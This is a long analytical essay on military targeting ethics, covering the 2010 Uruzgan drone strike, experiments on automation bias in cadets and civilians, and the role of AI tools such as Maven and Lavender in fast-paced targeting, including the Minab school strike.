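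The pilot and sensor operator did discuss the law. The pilot wondered how the possible presence of children would affect the rules of engagement, and the sensor operator replied that the ground commander was assessing proportionality and distinction. The pilot said he was "not worried from our standpoint so much". The decision was indeed the commander's, but he relied on the crew for information about the convoy. The sensor operator also suggested that if the convoy opened fire, any civilian casualties would be the enemy's responsibility. This was legally wrong, because an attacker must still consider proportionality when the enemy opens fire or hides behind civilians.

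Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses the strike to criticise the assumption that civilian harm is acceptable, however regrettable, whenever an attack complies with the law. He argues that a preoccupation with compliance crowded out other scrutiny of the scene. The crew's talk fits this description, as they discussed what would make a strike permissible and gave little thought to the simpler possibility that these were families on a journey.

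Shortly before seven, two F-15 jets flew over and the convoy turned west, away from Khod. The analysts in Florida concluded that it was leaving. The coordinator answered that it might be outflanking the Americans, and the lead analyst's assessment never reached the controller. The pilot later defended the flanking theory as "the most conservative call" because it protected the soldiers on the ground, whose voices he could hear. This surprised one of McHale's officers, a former brigade commander, who took a conservative call to mean not firing.

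In the last exchange about children, the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. After hearing the answer, he said that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. That is true of a child who is using a weapon, but an unarmed teenager in the back of a car has the same legal protection as a toddler, so the exchange did not settle whether the convoy contained civilians.

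### What the investigation blamed and what it recommended

McHale found that the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" had deprived the ground commander of vital information, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*. One of his investigators found 19 passages in the transcript in which the crew seemed inclined to confirm the convoy as a good target, and 13 in which it altered the analysts' assessments in that direction. The crew's squadron commander objected that this was talk inside the control station and never affected the pilot's radio reports. He added that the ground controller had leaned towards a strike before the crew did.

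The table shows that two of the analysts' messages changed on the way to the radio or did not get there, which weakens the first part of that defence. The second part is stronger, because at 05:38 the controller was already saying that the ground commander wanted to "take out the whole lot of them". Gregory sees merit in both the account that others had built the case for a strike and the account that the crew joined in enthusiastically without challenging it.

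McHale also severely criticized the command posts. At the headquarters in Kandahar, a captain who had held the job for three weeks ran the night shift while the three more senior officers slept. He watched the drone's video on a large screen and did not wake anyone. His replacement, who took over at 07:35, noticed that the convoy was moving away from Khod and fetched a military lawyer, but by then little time remained. The ground commander had requested aircraft as a precaution, but by the time the request reached the helicopter crews' base, it described troops already under attack.

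Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, argues that people are morally blameworthy only if they understand the situation, are able to intervene and have real control over their decision. She excuses people who were misinformed by others, unless they kept themselves from learning more. By these criteria, the ground commander has at least a partial excuse, but the crew has less of one because the contrary reports were on its own screen.

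General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. A letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The Army could not discipline an Air Force crew, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate it. The US Air Force's statement (2010) was milder than McHale's report and described "discrepancies" in communication and decision-making among both air and ground units.

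The training recommendations were mostly procedural. U.S. Forces Afghanistan called for standard terminology for stressful operations, intensive instruction in identifying and engaging combatants under the rules, retraining in how to report civilian casualties, and new Air Force guidance on tactics, techniques and procedures for drones. Army guidance later warned that a word such as "flanking" can lead people to assume hostile intent without good grounds. These changes are worthwhile, and a fixed vocabulary might have kept "children" from becoming "possible children", but they would have done less about the crew's irritation at hearing of children at all. The recommended case studies and demanding practice scenarios come closest to addressing that irritation, because they could have trainees receive an unwelcome report.

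### Whether distance explains the failure

Distance cannot explain why the people involved in Uruzgan judged differently. The crew was far away and in no danger, and some of its talk was callous, which could suggest moral disengagement through distance. But the analysts who reported the children were also in the United States, looking at the same video, and the ground controller, who was close enough to be in danger, wanted a strike from early on.

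Their jobs explain more. The lead analyst worked for a contractor and told investigators that she had to be "100 per cent OK" with any assessment she made, because the Air Force could complain to her employer. The crew had to support the American soldiers in Khod and was in constant radio contact with them. It had the close human bond described in the second prediction with these soldiers, but formed no such attachment to the Afghans, whom it watched for over three hours while adding details to the story it had begun with.

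The roles were almost reversed in an earlier strike, near Kunduz in September 2009. Two F-15 pilots saw a crowd around a pair of hijacked fuel tankers and, reluctant to bomb, proposed flying low to scatter the people instead. A German commander on the ground overruled them by declaring that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although his base was 10 km away. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 60 to more than 140. The pilots had less time to watch than a drone crew and still saw a reason not to bomb, but they gave way when the commander insisted.

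Being closer helps people notice things. At Uruzgan, the drone crew had passed on a count of "no females" after watching for three hours. The helicopter crews stopped firing after their first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present.

A study by Larry Lewis, cited by Gregory, suggests a more general problem with drones. It used records from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 and found that drones were ten times more likely than conventional aircraft to cause civilian casualties when they released weapons. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the crews' judgment, since drones may have had different kinds of target. It also rests on a small share of the air war, as drones released 278 of the 5,102 weapons that coalition aircraft used in Afghanistan in 2010.

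### Sparrow's doubts and Chapa's reply

Robert Sparrow doubts that a pilot in no danger can acquire the traditional military virtues, an argument that *The Virtuous Drone Pilot* (Chapa, 2014) sets out and answers. Sparrow considers honour, loyalty, courage and mercy, and ties the first three to a willingness to face personal risk. Military loyalty, for example, usually means being ready to suffer hardship and even death for one's unit, and a drone pilot in an air-conditioned room has no occasion to show that readiness. Mercy means sparing someone one would be justified in killing. Sparrow thinks drone pilots will have less room for it because superiors can more plausibly expect people who are not in danger to follow an order to kill.

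Chapa, who was a US Air Force captain when he wrote the thesis, disputes both steps. He doubts that soldiers need a special set of virtues defined by risk. He says there can be virtuous grocers and electricians, and that a drone pilot can show the same honour and courage in a different setting. This is close to Hovd's view of courage. Chapa also argues that drone pilots do face risks. Killing may harm them psychologically, and an enemy with long-range weapons could attack their bases at home. He suggests that their work may even count as a sacrifice, because they bear these risks for the benefit of others.

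The argument from risk is the weaker of the two. How much danger pilots face at home depends on the enemy, and Chapa accepts that Sparrow's point about physical risk might still apply to a war against a group such as al-Qaeda. The chance of later distress also does not make a pilot brave unless the pilot knows of it and goes ahead for a good reason.

Chapa's first reply fits Uruzgan better. The crew's most useful courageous act would have been to tell the controller, "Our analysts think they're leaving." The crew would have faced no physical danger, only the risk of annoying a colleague or being wrong about a threat to American soldiers. Its strong loyalty made the message harder to send. The facts partly contradict Sparrow's expectation about mercy. People who are not in danger can wait, and a commander of the drone wing at Creech once boasted, "We own time." But the crew treated the danger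 to the soldiers in Khod as its own, so its physical safety made little difference, and it did not reason like people with time to spare.

### Whether working with machines binds people to the results

Alexander, a US Navy lieutenant commander, extends the second prediction from drones to autonomous weapons. Some writers expect these weapons to spare soldiers moral injury because the machine does the killing. *A Taste of Armageddon*, an article in the Journal of Military Ethics, examines whether armed forces would then be obliged to use them, and weighs the benefit against the danger of moral deskilling. Alexander doubts that the weapons would prevent this injury. He thinks operators may become "enmeshed" with the machine and feel responsible for what it does, even if they did not choose the target.

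Alexander draws first on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool acting together form a new "collective". In Latour's example, a chimpanzee uses a stick to reach a banana it could not reach alone. Alexander compares this to a Marine with a rifle, who cannot control the bullet after it leaves the barrel but still feels responsible for where it lands. An officer likewise answers for Marines who act out of sight.

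Alexander's second argument draws on bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some gave their robots names and held something like funerals for them, and a few soldiers put themselves in danger to protect a robot. His third argument uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. We would think less of the driver if he felt no worse than a bystander. Alexander expects the operator of an autonomous weapon that kills civilians to feel something similar to what the driver feels.

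He calls all this a theoretical exploration. The truck driver example gives good reason to think that people can feel responsible for what they did not control. But that feeling would come after the harm, and it might make an operator more careful next time or might only damage them. Devitt warns that operators in teams of people and AI may become detached, act as "extreme moral witnesses" or suffer moral injury.

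The bomb-disposal example also poses a problem for Alexander, because those soldiers grew attached to the robot, and nothing shows that they felt any closer to the people an armed machine might kill. Attachment to the soldiers in Khod made it harder for the drone crew to accept contrary evidence, and an operator who thinks of a weapon as a teammate might likewise be slow to doubt its choice of target. Alexander wants operators to get more moral education as machines take over lethal decisions, and wants ordinary exercises to include ethical dilemmas with AI systems. These could include cases where a machine the operator trusts is wrong.

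## How a machine's recommendation changes an operator's judgment

In Uruzgan, analysts correctly reported children and the drone crew downplayed the report. People who study decision-support software worry more about the opposite error, in which an operator accepts a wrong report because a machine produced it. Several recent experiments, three of them with officer cadets, have tried to measure how often this happens, and their results seem to conflict. Labels on a screen made no detectable difference to a group of Australian cadets, while civilians in another experiment reversed most of their decisions when a robot's answer differed from theirs, even though the robot's answers were random.

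### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it omits, despite contrary evidence. Psychologists call these mistakes errors of commission and errors of omission, respectively. In the case of the white pickup, confirming the truck as hostile because of its label would be an error of commission, and overlooking the two unlabelled figures would be an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to catch because the screen shows nothing to disagree with.

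*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why people rely on machines too much. The first is that people prefer to reach decisions with the least effort, and a machine's answer saves them work. The second is Cummings's "moral buffer", which lets an operator share the blame if the decision turns out badly. The first reason suggests that people will defer more when they are tired or the task is hard, and the second that they will defer more when a mistake would be terrible, which is when their own judgment matters most.

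People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. Military history has examples of both errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The units involved routinely relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

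A general rule to trust machines less would therefore have prevented some disasters and caused others. Operators need to know how far to trust a particular output in a particular setting, and they can easily misjudge this.

### What a hostile label is worth

Suppose that 5% of the vehicles on a road are hostile, and that the software correctly labels 90% of the hostile vehicles and 90% of the harmless ones. When it flags a vehicle as hostile, an operator who has heard that the software is "90% accurate" may think the vehicle is 90% likely to be hostile, but the actual probability is about 32%.

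Of 1,000 vehicles on that road, 50 are hostile, and the software flags 45 of them. The other 950 are harmless, but the software wrongly flags a tenth of them, which makes 95. It flags 140 vehicles altogether, and only 45 of those are hostile, or about one in three. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(hostile, given a flag) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

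The flag is still useful, because it raises the probability that a vehicle is hostile from 5% to 32%. But harmless vehicles are so common on this road that most flags are wrong. If half of the vehicles were hostile, a flag from the same software would be right 90% of the time.

A human check can make the flag much more reliable. Suppose a crew examines all 140 flagged vehicles and is also right 90% of the time about both hostile and harmless ones. It would confirm about 40 of the 45 hostile vehicles and about 10 of the 95 harmless ones, so 81% of the vehicles it confirmed would be hostile. If the same crew accepted the flag half the time without looking carefully, it would confirm about 43 hostile vehicles and 52 harmless ones, and the figure would drop to 45%. If it accepted every flag, the figure would be 32%, the same as without a check, and the check would only cause delay. This calculation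 assumes that the crew and the software make mistakes independently. If the same haze misleads both, the crew's check improves reliability less.

Even at 81%, nearly one in five confirmed vehicles is harmless. Whether 81% is high enough to justify an attack is a legal and moral question, which an operator cannot resolve with Bayes' rule. An operator who assumes the flag is correct may not realise that the question needs an answer.

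### The Australian shooting scenes

Boshuijzen-van Burken and her co-authors work at the Military Ethics Research Lab and Innovation Network (MERLIN) at the University of New South Wales in Canberra. In August and September 2024 they tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, 54 in a first round and 27 in a second. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission with a weapon operated remotely from a shelter 500 metres away. The cadets watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each, moving a crosshair with a mouse. They could click to shoot the person who appeared or let the clip run out. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the briefing warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

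In half of the clips, someone came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, wearing military or civilian clothes. In the other half, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers added text labels, some correct and some wrong, to some of the clips to imitate Athena AI, a commercial product that detects and names objects on a screen. A decision counted as correct if the cadet shot a person with a weapon or spared a person with a camera or phone.

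The labels had no significant effect in the first round. The researchers suspected that the film was too clear for anyone to need them, so they darkened and blurred it for the second round. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no significant difference. In four statistical models, one for each set of scenes in each round, the labels were never significant, while the object in the person's hand was significant in three.

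With the blurred film, cadets did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2% correct) than with right ones (69.4%) or none (66.7%). Each step between these percentages is about three decisions out of 108, so the differences are probably due to chance. The paper presents the percentages as results for the cabin scenes alone, but they average to the totals for all the scenes.

The cadets' own accounts suggest that they did not ignore the labels entirely. When the film was blurred, cadets reported a negative effect on their decision in 45.2% of answers about wrong labels and a positive effect in 37.7% of answers about correct labels. Many also wrote that they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake.

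In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article about the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think soldiers may simply ignore military AI and prefer to rely on what they see for themselves. Optimists, who expect the AI to save civilians, and pessimists, who expect it to weaken soldiers' judgment, both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. Dobos and colleagues also point out that they had told the cadets beforehand that the labels could be wrong.

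This is a fair challenge to both sides, but the experiment's design made the labels easy to disregard. Half of the labels were wrong, so they were no better than chance, and a cadet who ignored them was judging their value correctly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the same cadets would treat software that is right nine times out of ten.

### Whether the cadets held back or fired too readily

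Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that with clear film the cadets decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. On this reading, the cadets' main fault was failing to protect their colleagues.

The percentages show the opposite, because the chart groups the clips by what the cadet did rather than by what the cadet should have done. Cadets were right in 96.1% of their decisions to hold fire but only 68.9% of their decisions to shoot, so about three in ten of the people they shot had no weapon.

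The overall scores support this second reading. Half of the scenes showed a weapon, so on the researchers' reading the overall score should be 82.5%, midway between 96.1% and 68.9%, but it was 77.6%. To get that score, the cadets must have fired in about 68% of the clips, and in about 72% when the film was blurred.

In the model for the cabin scenes, when a person in military clothing had a wrong label, cadets had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly if the person held a rifle and 32% if the person held a camera. The only correct response to a camera was to hold fire, so these estimates imply that cadets shot about two out of three of the people holding cameras. The estimates for blurred film imply that they shot four out of five.

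The researchers chose an unusually shaped camera because soldiers do encounter objects that neither they nor their software have seen before. But the orders required positive identification, so a cadet who could not make out the object had a reason to wait. Most cadets were confident that they had decided correctly even when they had not, so they had little reason to look again. They were more confident with the blurred film than with the clear one.

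The small samples also weaken the finding that labels have no effect. Each model of the blurred scenes uses data from 27 cadets, with six clips each. For a soldier with a rifle in the cabin scenes, the model estimated that cadets decided correctly 87% of the time with a wrong label and about 70% of the time with no label. A gap that large would matter greatly in combat, but the experiment was too small for it to be statistically significant.

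The clips were also slow. Several cadets felt no urgency, and some thought the enemy behaved too obviously. A gunner with 20 seconds and a clear view of a rifle has little need for a label identifying it. Every scene had a single right answer that depended on one object, so none tested proportionality or any other hard moral question. The researchers recommend longer and more ambiguous scenarios, with software that is right about 80% of the time.

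### Advice that people cannot check

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied people who could no longer see the evidence they were judging. They showed each participant eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant answered from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, which agreed with the participant's half the time, at random. The participant could then keep or change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but never told them which answers were right.

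The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. These changes lowered their accuracy from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The online participants also reversed about two-thirds of their decisions on whether to fire.

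When the robot happened to agree with participants, they almost never changed their answers, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A second opinion that is right only by chance should not make anyone more confident. A commander who hears that the operator and the software agree may likewise become too confident if the operator is sure only because of the software.

Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, lists anthropomorphism, the habit of treating machines as people, as one way decision support could undermine moral agency. Holbrook and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing robots that differed in how humanlike they looked and behaved. Participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when an expressive humanoid disagreed with them, and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. The difference was statistically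 detectable but small, so making military software look plainer would probably do little to reduce deference.

Participants had some reason to defer to the robot, so it is only partly fair to call them foolish, as the word "overtrust" implies. They were unsure of their own answers, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100. The robot had introduced itself as fallible but programmed to process imagery, and the online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves. If it had been better, changing their answers would have been sensible. Participants also used some judgment, as they were more likely to change an answer that was wrong, and less likely to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies.

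The participants had no way to learn that the advice was worthless, and real operators often lack such feedback too. The comparison has limits, since the participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the memory task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

### Whether training and familiarity help

Officers might resist bad advice better than civilians, because they know more about the task or about AI. Horowitz and Kahn studied knowledge of AI in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, then classified ten aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most of their answers, they received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers.

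In Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 people, those with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make some operators more prone to automation bias. The finding for the most knowledgeable people is less certain than the finding for the least experienced, because only 25 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

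In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

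The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). This information made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, though they say they cannot prove it.

The cadets were also better at the task itself. They got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. People who can see the answer for themselves have less reason to take advice. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at recognising aircraft is probably not the whole explanation. But West Point selects its students, and no adjustment can fully account for that. The two surveys were also three years apart,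 and the public became much more familiar with AI in that time.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that training had not reduced algorithm aversion. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but that would have left far fewer than the 516 trials they report for the cadets. Each of the 236 cadets completed five easy trials, and 44% of all trials included AI advice, so about 520 easy trials would have included it. The researchers therefore seem to have counted every easy trial with AI advice. If so, in many of the "rejections" the cadet kept a correct answer that the software had just confirmed.

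### Advice about what is right

All of these tasks had a correct answer, but an adviser can also recommend a moral choice on which reasonable people disagree. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which 62 US military cadets spent three months with an adviser in a realistic command-and-control exercise. Forty-one worked with a robot that had a human-like face, and the other 21 worked with a person. Both advisers helped with the same work, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

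At the end, the cadets considered an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. They chose from five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians to the reverse, with three compromises in between. They first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, even if more civilians died, and they chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended that they minimise civilian deaths, even if more soldiers died, and they chose a third time.

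After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. After the second, 28 of those 30 changed it again, 16 of them back to their original answer. About a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had started, and only one finished less protective.

The robot and the human had similar influence. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. But the groups were small, so the true difference could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. The experiment also cannot show whether three months of working together increased the adviser's influence, because it had no comparison group without that period.

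Some cadets might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again, and the study had no comparison group that answered the question three times without advice. But being asked again would probably have moved cadets in both directions, and every cadet who changed after the second recommendation moved towards protecting civilians. The advice therefore probably had some effect, although some cadets may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

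A more serious problem is that every cadet received the advice in the same order, with the recommendation to minimise total deaths first and the recommendation to protect civilians last. The cadets' strong shift back towards protecting civilians could mean that they cared more about this goal, or only that the latest advice has the most influence. The researchers could have separated these explanations by reversing the order for half of the cadets.

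The cadets' written reasons changed along with their choices. After the first recommendation, 49% mentioned reducing the total number of deaths and 33% mentioned protecting civilians. After the second, the figures were 22% and 57%. Very few wrote that they were simply following the adviser. Some cadets with the robot adviser said they did not trust a computer's morals, but the robot group as a whole changed their answers about as often as the cadets with a human adviser.

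The advice may have reminded the cadets of something important, which they then weighed for themselves. This would be an exercise of moral autonomy, and good human advisers influence people in the same way. Alternatively, the cadets may have adopted whichever answer the adviser recommended last and found a reason for it afterwards, in which case the reason would not have guided their choice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask the cadets again some weeks later without an adviser, or have the adviser support a recommendation with an obviously poor argument and see who objected.

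### Why the results differ

The studies gave people different evidence to work with, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict.

| Experiment | What people could check | How often the advice was right | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | The object, on film for up to 20 seconds | Half of the labels | No significant effect |
| Kahn and colleagues (cadets) | The shape of the aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds | About half the time | Cadets switched in about 8% of trials with wrong advice |
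| Holbrook and colleagues | Nothing, once the symbol had gone | Half the time, at random | People reversed 58% and 67% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
| *Robots in the moral loop* | No agreed answer to check against | Does not apply | 30 of 62 cadets changed their choice |

People seem to rely more on advice when their own evidence is weak. In the laboratory experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had begun with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. In the Australian experiments, cadets were more likely to say that the labels had affected them when the film was blurred. This is partly reasonable, since people who cannot see well should look for help. But it also means that operators will defer most when the picture is dark or the figures are only a few pixels high, which is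 when image-recognition software is also likely to make mistakes.

A slow clip helped the Australian cadets because it gave them more time to look at the object. Participants in the memory task could think for as long as they liked, but they could no longer see the symbol, so thinking longer gave them no new evidence. An operator therefore benefits from extra time mainly by using it to get more evidence, such as another camera angle. In real campaigns, operators may have very little time for review.

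Holbrook and colleagues suggest that requiring people to deliberate before they see a recommendation might reduce overtrust. But their participants had already chosen an answer before they received the robot's recommendation, and they reversed it more often than not. Asking operators to record a judgment first may still be worthwhile, because it shows what they thought before the software influenced them. It is unlikely to be enough to prevent overtrust if they have no further evidence with which to defend that judgment.

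People also treat a machine differently after seeing it make mistakes. The Australian cadets could see when a label contradicted the film, and many stopped trusting the labels, including the correct ones. Practice with deliberately faulty advice could make operators dismiss a useful tool, unless it also teaches them when the tool fails. Cadets can't check moral advice against film, so they have to examine the argument for a recommendation to judge whether it gives too little weight to civilian lives.

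In all three of the experiments with a correct answer, the advice was right only about half the time. No armed force would knowingly field software that poor, but better software may be more dangerous in one respect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. An operator might work for months in an area where half of the vehicles are hostile and see that nine in ten of those the software flags as hostile really are. If the unit then moves to a road where only 5% are hostile, two flags in three will be wrong, but the labels will look the same.

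## Speed, volume and divided responsibility in AI-assisted targeting

An operator with extra time can look for more evidence, but a large air campaign may allow little extra time or evidence. The experiments on machine advice gave one person one decision at a time. In a campaign, many people work on a target before anyone attacks it, and each sees only part of the file. Even a perceptive and courageous officer may have no opportunity to exercise moral judgment, because a crucial fact never reaches her or because forty more cases are waiting.

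### From sensor to strike

Suppose a database lists a walled compound as a militia headquarters. Armed forces vary in how they organise the work, but an attack on a fixed site like this usually begins with collecting information from satellites, drones, intercepted calls and informants. Collection managers see a queue of requests and decide where to point the sensors. If nobody asks for a new picture of the compound, the old one stays in the file.

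The next step is fusion, in which software combines the sources into a single display. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the main American example, draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. An analyst decides whether the combined picture is credible, but may see little more than a marker on a map and a summary. Maven can also mislabel objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The system may have improved since.

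A targeting officer then nominates the compound, which means proposing it for attack and explaining how destroying it would serve the campaign. The officer chooses from sites that someone has already recorded as military and that software may have ranked.

A military lawyer then advises on distinction and proportionality, while other staff estimate civilian harm based on the weapon's blast, the type of building and the number of people likely to be nearby. The lawyer and the staff usually start from the identification in the file, so a mistaken identification can make the harm estimate too low. For example, if the file wrongly describes a building as a headquarters, the staff may count everyone inside as a fighter and expect no civilian deaths.

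The commander who approves the attack sees a condensed version of all this, perhaps a picture, a reason, a number and the lawyer's view. A crew then receives the coordinates. The crew of a destroyer firing a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away cannot see the compound, so nobody at the end of this process can notice two small figures at a well.

If the analyst, the targeting officer and the lawyer all relied on the same database entry, they have checked the compound only once between them, though the commander may think that several people have checked it independently.

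### Minutes per case

The time available for each case depends on the number of reviewers, how long each can spend reviewing, and the number of nominations:

minutes per case = (reviewers × minutes each can review) / nominations

Suppose a headquarters has four reviewers on a twelve-hour shift, and each spends ten hours reviewing. Together they have 2,400 minutes.

| Nominations per shift | Time if one person reviews each case | Time each person has if two review it |
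|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 120 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 480 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

If software lets the staff nominate twelve times as many targets and nobody hires more reviewers, a reviewer who had an hour for each target now has five minutes. That is enough time to read a summary but probably not to get a new satellite image. Requiring two reviewers per target, with no extra staff, halves the time each has for it. Reviewers can save time on easy cases and use it on hard ones, but only if they recognise which are hard, and a case looks easy when its summary is confidently worded, even if the underlying file is outdated.

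The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 people.

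These totals don't show how long anyone spent on a target, since staffs can prepare fixed targets long before a war. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* provides more direct evidence, relayed from a Bloomberg investigation. People familiar with the Pentagon's review said that preparing proposed target lists could take hours in earlier conflicts, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven helped staff cut much of this work to minutes.

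### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about review times comes from an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that software called Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. The check was mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from checking a sample that about 10% of the people marked had been marked by mistake.

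One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and checking their sex would have cleared almost none of the men among them. These figures depend on anonymous testimony and cover everyone marked, whether or not they were attacked.

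The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules. This description contradicts the officers' account of what the software did. The verification requirement is easier to reconcile with their account of review, because an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Ringquist and Thompson accept that AI shortened Israeli decisions from minutes or hours to seconds.

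Computer logs could help settle the dispute by showing when an officer opened each file, what they read and when they approved it. Filler calls this traceability and distinguishes it from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the outcome. He argues that AI can leave better evidence than human memory. That evidence helps only if someone independent of the targeting staff can examine it.

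### What is known about the Minab strike

On the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian authorities said at least 168 people died. President Trump initially blamed Iran, which does not have Tomahawks. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school.

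The Pentagon had still not published its findings in mid-October 2026, and an official said the investigation was continuing. Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A criminal conviction would require stronger proof. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work.

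The details of how the mistake happened come mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They said the school occupied land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and that the main targeting database still listed the site as military. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The New York Times had reported that targeting officials used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because commercial images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and painted play areas.

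The officials also described cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which map a target's surroundings, assess whether civilians are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site.

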